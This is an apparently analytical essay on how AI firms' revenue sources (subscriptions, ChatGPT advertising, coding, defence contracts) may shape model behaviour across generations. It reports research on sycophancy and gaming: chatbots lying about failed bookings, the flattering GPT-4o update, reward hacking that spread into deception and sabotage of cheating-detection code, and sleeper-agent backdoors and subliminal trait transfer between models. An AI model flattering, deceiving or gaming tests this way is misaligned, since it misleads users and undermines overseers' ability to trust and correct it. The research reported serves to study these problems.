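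Every base model already deferred to claims in the question, and gave more weight to those from a professor than to those from an unreliable source. But base models mostly kept their answers when faced with a bare objection, while every post-trained model abandoned its answers more often than its base model did, however confident it had been. When the objection named another answer, most post-trained models gave up answers they were confident in about as readily as those they were unsure of.

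This gives the baseline that the second part of the four-part test requires. A chatbot may learn from human writing to believe users' claims too readily, before anyone rewards it for winning approval. It probably learns in post-training to back down when a user complains, but Yao and colleagues did not vary the training target, so they can't say whether approval ratings were the cause.

Brief further training is often enough to change a model's behaviour. Williams and colleagues overcame Llama's safety training in a few rounds, and El and Zou changed their models' behaviour with a single pass through the training data. The effects can spread well beyond the training examples. *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally* (2025) found that models trained on narrow sets of bad examples, such as insecure code, incorrect mathematics and mistaken medical advice, became more dishonest in unrelated tests.

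Safety data did not reliably prevent the habits that Williams and colleagues had produced. Even when safety data made up as much as 75 per cent of the training data, harmful behaviour fell only a little. Filtering out conversations that another model judged harmful worked better, but the model then stopped lying about failed bookings and instead learned to talk users out of booking, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

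The behaviour seems to have persisted because the simulated users kept rewarding it, rather than because of lock-in. To test for lock-in, the researchers would have had to stop using the users' ratings and train the model for something else.

Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic came closer to such a test in *Sleeper Agents* (2024). They trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and deliberately flawed code when it gave 2024. Later safety training did not remove the habit, especially in the larger models. The researchers planted this habit on purpose, but the therapy chatbot that treated 2 per cent of its users differently acquired a similar conditional habit by accident. A habit that appears in every conversation is easy to notice and train away, but one that depends on a rare cue could survive many rounds of later training because few of the new examples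 contain the cue.

### How traits pass between models

If a developer starts again from a new base model instead of reusing the old weights, an early norm can reach the new model only through data or people. Alex Cloud and colleagues found that traits can pass between models through data in a way they called "subliminal learning". Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026) describe the method and repeat part of it in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*.

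Cloud and colleagues instructed a "teacher" model to love a particular animal, for example pandas, and asked it to continue lists of random numbers. They discarded any output that contained anything other than numbers, then trained a "student", a fresh copy of the same original model, on 10,000 of the lists. When asked for its favourite animal, the student named pandas more often than a control student did, although the lists contained only numbers. They found that the effect also worked with computer code and written reasoning, and that it could transmit harmful tendencies.

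Their theory of why this happens assumes that the teacher and student started as the same model (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026, *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*). In the simplest case, let *d* be the change in weights that gave the teacher its trait, and let *J* be a matrix that converts small changes in weights into changes in the model's output on the number task. The teacher's output then differs from the student's by about *Jd*. One step of training moves the student's weights by a positive multiple of *J*ᵀ*Jd*. The overlap between this step and *d* is proportional to |*Jd*|², which is never negative, so imitating the teacher's numbers tends to move the student towards the teacher's other changes too. The argument doesn't hold for a student with a different starting point, because the same weights have different effects in that model.

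Van der Weijden and colleagues confirmed the basic effect but found that it varied widely. In one test with Qwen2.5-7B, a student whose teacher favoured Donald Trump named him in about 78 per cent of its answers, compared with about 0.06 per cent for the control student. Students chose some animals less often after training on numbers from a teacher that favoured those animals. Chess moves transmitted preferences less well than numbers, and a third model, Ministral 8B, showed almost no effect. The researchers could not repeat the original experiments on GPT-4.1 because OpenAI no longer lets customers fine-tune it.

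Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, questioned how much this effect matters outside the laboratory. LoRA is a training method that saves computing power by leaving the original weights unchanged and training a small set of added ones. The effect disappeared when the researchers trained all the weights instead. It also depended on the hidden instructions that come before a conversation. At one setting, a student model named wolves in 50 per cent of its answers when those instructions matched the ones used in training and in 13 per cent when they were left out, compared with 9 per cent for the original model.

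Tang and colleagues then produced the effect while training all the weights of a very small model, Pythia-160M, so the effect doesn't require LoRA. They also tested whether the teacher and student have to share a base model. They tried many training settings and counted a run as a success if the student gave the teacher's favourite animal a higher probability than any control student did.

| Teacher and student | Successful runs | Median gain in successful runs |
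|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Pythia, same initial weights, different order of data | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Pythia, different initial weights and order of data | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Same OLMo model | 86% | 9.6 points |
| OLMo, different initial weights and text | 37% | 2.5 points |
| One Pythia, one OLMo | 14% | 2.5 points |

Traits can therefore pass between different base models, but much more weakly. The gains in the table exclude unsuccessful runs, so the typical effect is smaller still. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports no transfer between larger Qwen and OLMo models. After training on numbers from a Qwen teacher with a preference for cats, for example, an OLMo student named cats in 1.7 per cent of its answers, compared with 1.5 per cent before. The two results are compatible because Tang and colleagues searched many settings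 for any sign of transfer.

Models can also pass on more complicated habits this way. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), student models trained only on numbers tried to win a game by hacking it in 58 per cent of attempts. Developers often use models as judges, and *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that a judge can pass on a trait by scoring another model's answers during reinforcement learning. It detected no transfer when the judge came from a different base model.

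A student model may acquire a somewhat different trait from its teacher's. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that a teacher's favourite colour can make a student favour related colours. In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026), 53 of 56 students trained on numbers came to represent unrelated pictures as closer to the teacher's trait. In further tests with owls and the colour crimson, this happened even when the teacher hated them. A later system could therefore inherit an earlier system's preoccupation with something without inheriting its attitude towards it.

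Subliminal learning is most relevant when a company builds several versions of a chatbot on one base model and uses the older versions to generate or score training data. Switching to a new base model should prevent most of this transfer. It would not stop a successor from learning habits visible in the old chatbot's conversations, such as ending every answer with a question. Tang and colleagues also cite two 2026 studies in which preferences passed between model families through ordinary prose, even after researchers had filtered it.

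### Chatbot text and feedback from users

Some models appear to have picked up other companies' names from training text. The Chinese company iFlytek was accused of copying after its Spark model named OpenAI as its developer. iFlytek blamed widely used training data. In *I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus*, Li, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) found that seven of 27 models misidentified themselves in this way. The outputs of these seven differed from those of the models they named, so Li and colleagues concluded that the misidentifications were hallucinations rather than signs of copying.

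Their comparison is good evidence that the companies had not simply relabelled someone else's model. It doesn't rule out training on pages that contain ChatGPT's answers, which could teach a model to call itself ChatGPT even if most of its other behaviour differed from ChatGPT's.

*Just Ask* (2026) found that 11 of 41 models still named the wrong developer. Five named OpenAI, four named DeepSeek and four named Anthropic, with some naming more than one company. OpenAI's early lead may help explain why it was named most often, but DeepSeek was named as often as Anthropic despite becoming widely known only in early 2025. Prominence in recent text may matter as much as being first. Developers can also easily correct a wrong name once someone notices it, as iFlytek did with Spark.

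Chatbots could also affect their successors through users. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He et al., 2025) models an AI that learns from users' opinions while the users learn from the AI. Suppose there are 100 users. The AI gives each user's opinion a weight of λ₁, and each user gives the AI's summary a weight of λ₂, where a weight of 1 means trusting it as much as one's own view. Users don't realise that the summary already contains their own opinions, so they count the same evidence again. Each cycle from users to the AI and back multiplies the weight of old opinions by 100λ₁λ₂.

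If both weights are 0.1, the result is 1, and the group still eventually finds the truth. If it is above 1, old opinions gain weight faster than new evidence accumulates, and the group becomes certain of something false. Qiu and colleagues also simulated 100 people with GPT-4.1-Nano. On all four topics, including whether population decline is good for future generations, opinions gathered near one extreme.

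Evidence from real conversations is weaker. The researchers analysed a year of chats between 167,062 people and versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. By their main measure, the variety of moral, political and religious ideas in users' messages took a downward turn after each of three model updates. But over the whole year, variety fell among GPT-4's users and rose among GPT-3.5's. When the researchers followed individual heavy users, all six measures pointed towards less variety after updates, but only two were statistically significant. A new version may also be better at different tasks, which would change what people ask about even if it had learned nothing from earlier users.

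Qiu and colleagues studied beliefs, but an objective could reinforce itself in a similar way. If people get used to a flattering chatbot, they may give a blunt one lower ratings, and a developer that trains on those ratings will make the next chatbot flattering too. This would be path dependence, because the early product would have changed what later users reward.

### Following a norm across generations

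No experiment has yet followed a commercially trained norm through several real generations of models. El and Zou, Miceli-Barone and colleagues, and Williams and colleagues trained models for commercial targets but did not build successors. Research on subliminal learning examines how a teacher model passes traits to a student model, but mostly uses traits chosen for convenience, such as a favourite animal. Qiu and colleagues observed real model updates but did not know which conversations OpenAI had used for training.

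A proper test would begin with two copies of one model and train only the first to keep people talking. Both would then serve real users for some months. The researchers would then drop the engagement target and train a successor to each copy on that copy's conversations, starting from the old base model in one version of the experiment and a new one in another. After repeating this for several generations, they would compare the two families. If the first family still kept people talking longer, the original engagement training would probably be the cause, because all the later generations in both families would have had the same target.

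Academic researchers could run training experiments with small models and paid volunteers. For frontier models, only the developers have the conversations, the weights of earlier models and the records of what they rewarded in training.

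## Advertising, subscriptions and coding as the first income of frontier AI

Developers rarely publish those records, but outsiders can compare where AI companies get their money with what the companies build. A few times, a company has also explained a mistake in some detail.

### Where the money comes from

OpenAI's revenue rose from about $6.7 billion in the second quarter of 2026 to $10 billion in the third. Its finance chief, Sarah Friar, said that business revenue had doubled, consumer revenue had grown by 20 per cent, and each now provided about half of the total (Sun, 2026, *OpenAI's third-quarter revenue reportedly passes 67 billion yuan*). Those growth rates imply that consumers' share fell from about 63 per cent to about 51 per cent in three months.

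ChatGPT had about 1.2 billion weekly users in October, but only about 100 million people paid for it. OpenAI shows advertising mostly to people who don't pay, and advertising is still a small source of its income. EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026) puts advertising income at an annual rate of $2 billion before the holiday season and $3 billion after Cyber Monday, a busy online shopping day on 30 November. Forlini's *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* (2026) puts OpenAI's total at about $50 billion a year at the end of November, so advertising provided roughly 4 to 6 per cent. An annual rate extends a recent period to twelve months, so it will look high if that period includes Cyber Monday.

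Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was about $17 billion, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). Phoenix's *OpenAI's quarterly revenue reaches $10 billion for the first time* (2026) explains that this total is not directly comparable with OpenAI's, because Anthropic includes sales that cloud companies make on its behalf, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some such sales.

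Anthropic sells mainly to businesses, and coding has driven much of its growth. Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* reports that its annualized revenue rose from $87 million in January 2024 to more than $47 billion in May 2026. In February 2026 it was $14 billion. Claude Code, a tool that writes and edits software, accounted for more than $2.5 billion of that, or about 18 per cent. An analyst interviewed for Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money* called Claude Code the biggest catalyst for the company's growth. Coding's full share of revenue was larger, because other companies also pay to use Anthropic's models in their own coding tools.

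Google's AI income is harder to isolate. Its cloud business sells AI along with ordinary storage and computing, and AI also helps the company sell search advertising, which was a huge business long before chatbots.

A first profitable use, as defined here, only has to bring in substantial income. Despite such income, frontier AI is not profitable in the accounting sense. OpenAI, for example, had an operating loss of $10.9 billion in the third quarter. OpenAI's first profitable use was consumer subscriptions, which it began selling in February 2023, three years before its first advertisement. Anthropic's was selling businesses access to its models, and coding soon became the most important use of that access.

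Which source of income came first for the industry as a whole depends on where one starts. GitHub, a Microsoft subsidiary, began selling a coding assistant based on an OpenAI model in June 2022, five months before ChatGPT came out. Google's researchers had published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017, when advertising provided most of Google's income. Advertising could therefore be considered the oldest source of money for this technology, though it could also be considered one of the newest.

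Researchers can use these differences to test whether the first source of income has a strong effect. If it does, OpenAI's and Anthropic's models should differ in ways that match their customers, even where the two companies now sell similar products.

### Founding missions and later money

OpenAI began in December 2015 as a non-profit laboratory. Its founders wanted to advance AI "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". In 2019 it created a company that could take investment. It limited the first investors' returns to 100 times what they put in and left the non-profit's board in control. Microsoft invested $1 billion that July.

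OpenAI had hardly any customers when it changed its structure. It made the change because large models needed more computing power than donations could buy, so research costs altered the founders' plan before customers could influence it.

In November 2023 OpenAI's board used its legal authority to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft. The board could not run the company without them, and Altman was back within five days.

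In December 2024 OpenAI proposed a restructuring that would end its non-profit's control of the business. It dropped that part of the plan in May 2025, after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. The restructuring it completed that October removed the limit on investors' returns and turned the business into a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must consider a stated public purpose as well as profit. Microsoft received about 27 per cent of the shares. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26 per cent and appoints the directors.

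One part of the founding design therefore survived in a weaker form, and another did not. The surviving part was protected by law, because state officials supervise what happens to a charity's assets. In this it resembles the BBC's licence fee more than a habit that a firm cannot break.

OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft is a clearer example of an early deal that was hard to leave. For years it limited which cloud companies could sell OpenAI's models. Friar said that the contract had constrained OpenAI and that she had learned from Anthropic's success how much a company could gain by selling through several clouds (Yang, 2026, *OpenAI's third-quarter revenue expected to grow 50%*). She expects the new arrangements to help considerably in 2027. However, Microsoft's influence came from being an investor and supplier, and the restriction ended when the two companies renegotiated.

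Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021 and made it a public benefit corporation. They later added a Long-Term Benefit Trust, which holds special shares that let it elect directors. Augment Pulse describes the trust's members as financially disinterested.

The company's share filing of October 2026 showed how much of this design would survive a public listing. According to *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Fortune, 2026), the trust elects a majority of the board. The seven founders jointly control a single share that carries 50.1 per cent of the vote on almost everything else, leaving public shareholders with almost no control. Each founder has pledged to give away 80 per cent of their equity, which they can do without losing that vote.

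The founders' control ends once the joint holding company has had fewer than three of them for 90 days. The trust's power has no end date, but it can be amended. The young firms in the Stanford study mostly kept their founders' blueprints while a founder was still chief executive. Anthropic's founders are still in charge, so we would expect their design to have survived so far even if it is fragile.

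There is some sign that Anthropic's mission affects decisions that cost money. EconoTimes reports that in late 2026 the company delayed pre-training its next frontier model until at least January 2027. But a delay of some weeks is a small sacrifice for a company growing this fast, and better security is also good for business.

The founding missions have so far influenced who votes at these companies more than what they sell. Neither company set out to make coding tools, but both now compete hard to sell them. A mission such as making sure that advanced AI benefits everyone fits almost any product, so it gives managers little reason to refuse a profitable one.

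### The flattering version of GPT-4o

On 24 and 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. Users soon noticed that it praised nearly everything, and they posted conversations in which it complimented absurd business plans and congratulated someone for stopping their medication.

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update combined several changes, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believed that together they weakened the main reward, which had been keeping flattery in check. ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations sometimes made the problem worse.

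A useful training signal can suddenly do harm as its weight increases. Suppose the main reward gives an honest answer 0.7 and a flattering one 0.5, while users' ratings give them 0.4 and 0.8. If the ratings have a weight of *w* and the main reward a weight of 1 − *w*, the honest answer scores 0.7 − 0.3*w* and the flattering one 0.5 + 0.3*w*. The honest answer scores higher as long as *w* is below one-third. A developer could therefore raise the weight from 10 to 30 per cent and see no problem, then raise it to 40 per cent and get a model that favours flattering answers.

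OpenAI's checks had not caught this. The results of its standard tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but none of the tests OpenAI used to approve a release specifically measured sycophancy, and it released the update. On Sunday 27 April it changed the model's hidden instructions. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about a day.

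OpenAI then changed how it approves models. It said it would treat problems of personality, deception and reliability as reasons to block a release, even when the metrics looked good. It also promised to test for sycophancy, give more weight to testers' impressions, and let volunteers try models before release.

By the four-part test, this was a quick correction. OpenAI still had the old version and could easily return to it. The simulated users in Williams and colleagues' experiments kept rewarding bad behaviour throughout training, whereas here a public outcry reached the developers within days.

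But the incentive that produced the update remained. In *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (2025), the journalists Kashmir Hill and Jennifer Valentino-DeVries reported that users given the flattering version in the trial had been more likely to come back each day. That October, the head of ChatGPT told staff that a newer, safer version was not connecting with users. A memo set the goal of increasing daily users by 5 per cent before the end of the year.

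OpenAI sold no advertising in 2025, so subscriptions and competition were enough to explain this interest in daily use. The company wrote in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for*, published that August, that it cared less about time spent than about whether people had done what they came to do. It also looked at whether they returned daily, weekly or monthly, as a sign that the product was useful. This is close to the measure in the Tern example and just as ambiguous, because people return to a tool that flatters them as well as to one that works.

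Some of the resistance to change came from users. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with the less flattering GPT-5 in August 2025, many people complained that they had lost a companion, and the company quickly restored the old model for paying customers. GPT-4o had changed what some people wanted, but OpenAI removed it from ChatGPT in February 2026, when only about 0.1 per cent of users still chose it each day.

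*Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes how such attachments could form. In a study with OpenAI, 981 people talked to GPT-4o for five minutes a day over 28 days. Among those assigned to discuss personal matters, the preference for talking to a person about such things fell by 10.3 per cent and the preference for AI rose by 11.6 per cent. Preferences changed less among people who could talk about anything, and hardly changed among those assigned impersonal topics.

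Shi and colleagues call this path dependence, and argue that companies strengthen it by training chatbots to increase time spent, messages and return visits. The study supports only part of that argument, by showing that a month of conversation can change what people say they prefer. It didn't check whether the change lasted, or compare a chatbot trained for engagement with one that wasn't.

Chatbots also flattered their users before most of this income existed. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Mrinank Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic found flattery in five chatbots from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. People who compared answers for training tended to prefer the ones that agreed with them. The three companies had different customers but shared a training method, so the method explains the flattery better than any one source of revenue does.

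### Rewriting the rules for the model

A written rule has little effect when training rewards something else. The February 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how the company wants its models to behave, told them not to be sycophantic, but two months later OpenAI released its most sycophantic model.

On 29 October 2026 OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (OpenAI, 2026) makes faithfulness the foundation. A model should serve what people value, within limits that OpenAI sets and subject to human oversight, and should normally treat people's instructions as the clearest sign of what they value. OpenAI dropped much of the detailed guidance on style because it thinks more capable models need judgement for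 cases that the instructions don't cover.

A leading developer replaced much of the text of its written norms in one revision, less than four years after ChatGPT came out. This is good evidence that those norms are easy to change.

It is weaker evidence about the objectives themselves. What a person values can differ a lot from what earns a thumbs-up, as with the customer who would rather know that a flight booking has failed. The new document rightly favors what people value. But a developer still has to turn that into a score to train a model on it, and users' reactions are the easiest score to collect. OpenAI says it is exploring ways to teach models the reasons behind its principles, which might reduce its reliance on such scores.

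### How advertising came to ChatGPT

In 2024 Altman told an audience at Harvard that he thought of advertising as a "last resort". The Business Index's *Sam Altman Called Ads A Last Resort Now They're Worth $1 Billion* (2026) contrasts the remark with what followed. In 2025 OpenAI hired Fidji Simo, who had run the Facebook app, to lead its products. She wrote OpenAI's *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026), which set out the company's advertising principles that January.

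OpenAI's advertising principles are that advertising should support the company's mission, that it should not influence answers, that conversations should stay private from advertisers, and that users should have control over their data and a way to avoid advertisements. Under the last principle, long-term value, OpenAI says it does not optimise for time spent in ChatGPT and puts users' trust ahead of revenue.

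OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in the United States on 9 February 2026. Annualized ad income passed $100 million by spring, according to EMARKETER's *OpenAI and Smartly partnership is a glimpse at the future*, and $1 billion by 31 August. In October more than 100,000 advertisers were using the ad system, up from 20,000 in late August, and it covered 83 countries, according to The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries*.

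Google needed about three years from the launch of AdWords to reach $1 billion in annual revenue. ChatGPT already had hundreds of millions of users when OpenAI began testing ads, and an experienced advertising industry was waiting to sell to them. John Battelle, who wrote a history of Google's rise, thinks OpenAI is hoping to repeat it, although he doesn't regard the two cases as the same (Battelle (2026), *Comparing OpenAI’s Ad Platform to Early Google and Facebook Growth*).

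Suppose someone on the free plan asks ChatGPT which boots to take on a wet mountain walk. OpenAI's published explanations suggest roughly the following sequence.

1. The system checks whether this person may see advertisements. OpenAI shows them to adults on the free plan and on Go, a cheap subscription that costs $8 a month in the United States. It leaves out anyone who gives an age under 18 or whom it predicts to be under 18. The test also kept advertisements away from sensitive topics such as health, mental health and politics.
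2. ChatGPT writes its answer. OpenAI's head of advertising, Asad Awan, told reporters that paid placements have no bearing on the model that does this, as Quartz reports.
3. A separate system looks for suitable advertisements. In the February test it used the topic of the conversation, past chats and earlier reactions to advertisements. People can turn off this personalisation, and the system then relies on the current conversation. Since then OpenAI has described a specialised language model that works out what a person wants over several messages and runs the auctions, according to Osmundson (2026), in *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads*.
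4. The system chooses among the advertisers. OpenAI at first said that the most relevant one would appear first. It later tested units with several advertisers, which it sells by second-price auction, according to MarTech's *OpenAI tests multi-advertiser ad placements in ChatGPT*. If the two highest bids are $3 and $2, the winner pays slightly more than $2.
5. ChatGPT displays the advertisement below the answer, with a label.

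Advertisers don't see users' conversations with ChatGPT. OpenAI said in *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) that advertisers would receive only totals, such as the number of views and clicks.

Advertisers wanted more information. Axios' *OpenAI launches self-serve ad platform* (2026) reports that on 5 May OpenAI began to let American businesses buy advertisements directly through Ads Manager and pay per click. In June it began to offer campaigns designed to generate purchases, according to Search Engine Land.

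Such campaigns require OpenAI to learn what people do after they leave ChatGPT. When the walker clicks on an advertisement, OpenAI adds a code to the shop's web address. The Pixel, a small program on the shop's website, stores the code in a cookie. If the walker buys boots within a set period, the program reports the sale, and OpenAI credits the advertisement. Shops can also report sales from their own computers through the Conversions API. If the code is missing, OpenAI may match other details or estimate. For sales inside mobile apps, it works with seven outside measurement firms.

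Users' conversations stay with OpenAI, while other companies' websites send it information about purchases. OpenAI had most of this arrangement in place within seven months, whereas Facebook took several years to build the same kind. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) reports that by the end of August most ad campaigns were billed by the click or aimed for an outcome such as a sale.

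Advertisers and their agencies already used these practices elsewhere, so OpenAI did not need to invent them. If any norm has become hard to change here, it is the advertising industry's standard for proof that an advertisement worked. MediaPost's *ChatGPT Ads Reaches $1B* (2026) notes that, only days before the $1 billion announcement, agencies were complaining that they saw no results from ChatGPT. OpenAI had no advertising history, so it had to adopt the industry's standard to win their money.

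### Whether the separation will hold

OpenAI keeps advertisements separate from ChatGPT's answers, which deals with the objection Google's founders raised in 1998 that advertising would bias search engines toward advertisers. Advertisers cannot pay to have ChatGPT recommend their products, and OpenAI reported in March that its measures of users' trust had not changed.

Critics of OpenAI's advertising test are more worried about what comes after it. Zoë Hitzig, an economist who worked at OpenAI, resigned as the test began. In *OpenAI Is Making the Mistakes Facebook Made. I Quit.* (2026), she expected the first advertisements to follow the company's principles but doubted that later ones would, because the business would give OpenAI strong incentives to override its own rules. Facebook had also made early promises about users' control over their data and later weakened them. She added that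 people tell chatbots about their health, relationships and beliefs believing that nobody is trying to sell them anything.

Anthropic made a similar argument in *Claude is a space to think* (2026), where it promised to keep Claude free of advertisements. It argued that even advertisements kept separate from the answers give a company a reason to want longer and more frequent conversations, and that advertising tends to spread once revenue targets include it. In its example of a person who has trouble sleeping, an assistant with nothing to sell would look for the cause, while one with advertisers has a reason to consider whether the conversation could lead to a purchase. Anthropic also mocked its rival's plans in its first Super Bowl commercials (Yang, 2026, *ChatGPT ads reach an annual rate of $1 billion*).

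Anthropic earns its money from businesses and subscribers, so its promise to avoid advertising costs it less than it would cost a company with a billion free users. Anthropic said it would explain its reasons if it had to revisit the decision. The promise is less than a year old, and WhatsApp and Netflix both said they disliked advertising but later adopted it when their owners or their growth changed.

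The incentive can be written as a simple product:

advertising income = advertisements shown × clicks per advertisement × price per click.

OpenAI could keep its promise not to optimise for time spent and still gain from changes that users would dislike. If someone asks about an old pair of boots that leaks, an answer that explains how to waterproof them may end the conversation, while one that compares five new pairs invites further questions, and each reply is another place for an advertisement. OpenAI can profit from the comparison even if no advertiser pays to influence what it says.

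Awan has said that being paid by the click gives OpenAI a reason to improve relevance and targeting, according to AdExchanger. Digiday's *OpenAI opens up ChatGPT ads manager to the U.S* reports that OpenAI's advertising executives also insist that users' experience comes before advertisers' returns. Both statements can be true while advertising brings in about 5 per cent of revenue, but they would conflict more often if it brought in half.

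Outsiders can partly test whether advertising is kept separate from the answers. People on the more expensive plans see no advertisements, so a researcher could send the same thousand shopping questions from free and paid accounts and count how often the answers suggest buying something. If both accounts used the same model and settings, a difference would be hard to explain unless advertising had influenced the answers. Finding no difference would suggest that the system that displays advertisements doesn't affect the answers, but it wouldn't rule out an effect from training, since a model trained to encourage shopping would do so for everyone. To test for an effect from training, a researcher would need answers saved from before February 2026.

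### Coding and tasks with checkable answers

By contrast, customers who pay for coding affect which tasks developers choose for training. In a typical task, the developer gives a model software with a known fault and asks it many times for a repair. A program then tests each repair and gives a reward of 1 if the software passes and 0 if it doesn't.

Grading code by running tests is cheap. Suppose a developer has 1,000 coding tasks and lets the model try each one 16 times. If running the tests costs 5 cents an attempt, the grading costs $800. If the task is instead to write a hospital discharge letter, and a doctor charges $50 to grade each attempt, the grading costs $800,000. Developers can use another model as the grader, but the model being trained may then learn to get high scores without writing better letters.

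Demand and ease of training therefore both favour coding. Friar attributed OpenAI's growth among businesses to its coding and cybersecurity products, and the company has moved resources to Codex, its coding tool, while dropping projects such as its video app. Maxwell Zeff's *Silicon Valley bets big on 'environments' to train AI agents* (2025) cites a report that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion in a year on simulated workplaces where models practise such tasks.

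But customers are only part of the explanation. DeepSeek, a Chinese company financed by a hedge fund, did not depend on coding customers when it released its R1 model in January 2025, but it still trained the model mainly on mathematics and coding problems with checkable answers. During training, an early version's score on a mathematics competition rose from 15.6 to 71 per cent. This use of the newcomer comparison suggests that developers would favour such tasks even without Claude Code's revenue. The leading companies also want models that can write code for their own AI research.

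Training on code has mixed effects on other abilities. In *To Code, or Not To Code?* (2024), Viraat Aryabumi and colleagues at Cohere trained small models with and without code in the pre-training text. The best mixture with code improved reasoning in ordinary language by about 8 per cent and knowledge of the world by about 4 per cent, compared with text alone. So training on code can also help customers who don't write code.

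Post-training on a narrow set of tasks improves other abilities less reliably. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Maggie Huan and colleagues (2025) examined more than 20 open models trained to reason and found that most of those that had become good at mathematics did not improve similarly in other areas. When the researchers trained one model only on mathematics, reinforcement learning mostly preserved its other abilities, while training it to imitate worked solutions often damaged them.

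A company can also focus on only so much at once. In January 2026 a user complained to Altman that newer versions of ChatGPT wrote worse prose than GPT-4.5. Altman agreed that OpenAI had "screwed that up" and said it had put most of its effort for GPT-5.2 into reasoning, coding and engineering. He expected later models to write better. One kind of demand had clearly crowded out another, but by his account OpenAI could repair the damage by changing its priorities.

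A habit of cheating may be harder to remove. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic taught a model ways to pass coding tests without solving the problem, then trained it on some of the company's real coding tasks. The model learned to cheat, and at the same point it became more deceptive in unrelated tests. When asked to help write a program to detect such cheating, it tried to sabotage the work in 12 per cent of cases.

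Later safety training with ordinary conversations made the model behave well in conversations, but it still misbehaved when it worked on tasks as an agent. This is the closest the evidence on coding comes to lock-in, because an attempt to change the behaviour partly failed. However, the researchers had told the model how to cheat. They also found that they could mostly stop the habit from spreading by saying in the training instructions that cheating was acceptable in that setting, though the model still cheated there.

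### Applying the four-part test

| | Subscriptions | Advertising | Coding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the use come early? | Yes, at OpenAI | Late at OpenAI, but before its planned listing in 2027 | Yes, at Anthropic |
| Does a practice reflect it? | Perhaps, in the attention to return visits | Yes in measurement tools; unknown for answers | Yes in the choice of training tasks, along with cheap grading |
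| Did the practice outlast the income? | Too early to judge | Too early to judge | Too early to judge |
| Did change fail or prove costly? | OpenAI withdrew the flattering model in days | Nobody has tried to remove it | Only in experiments, and then partly |

The third row is empty because each source of income is still important or growing. The fourth row depends on the third, because companies have had little reason to try to abandon practices that paying customers still want.

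OpenAI may provide the first real test, because the consumer share of its revenue fell by about 12 percentage points in a single quarter. If that continues, most of its income will soon come from businesses that want work finished quickly, and return visits will be a poor measure of success for much of what it sells. Anthropic is a natural comparison because it has earned most of its money from such customers for years. If OpenAI still judged its business products by daily use and Anthropic did not, OpenAI's consumer past would be a likely reason.

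## Armed forces as early customers of frontier AI

Defence contracts earn AI companies little compared with subscriptions or coding tools, but military officials have said more plainly than other customers how they want a model to behave. In early 2026 the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, told Anthropic to drop two limits on the use of its models. Anthropic refused, and the lawsuits that followed revealed many details that companies and armies usually keep secret.

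### From bans to contracts

In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested against the company's work on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone video. Google let the contract expire and pledged not to build AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violated international norms. OpenAI's usage policy later banned "military and warfare" uses.

OpenAI removed its ban on "military and warfare" uses in January 2024, though it still prohibited people from using its models to develop weapons or harm others. Google withdrew its pledge not to develop AI for weapons in February 2025, citing global competition for leadership in AI. Neither company earned much from selling language models to armed forces at the time, so dependence on existing military customers can't explain the changes. The companies may have wanted future contracts, and many people in the industry had also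 come to think that the United States needed the technology to compete with China.

Anthropic began working with the military at about the same time. According to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, American intelligence and defence agencies have used its model Claude since 2024. From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a separate set of models for national security work. By January 2026 the usage policy for this work allowed offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection, but it had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

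In July 2025, Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI each signed an agreement with the Pentagon worth up to $200 million over two years. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* describes more than 400 pages of contract documents that the outlet obtained through a lawsuit. The companies agreed to build prototypes for uses ranging from logistics to "warfighting".

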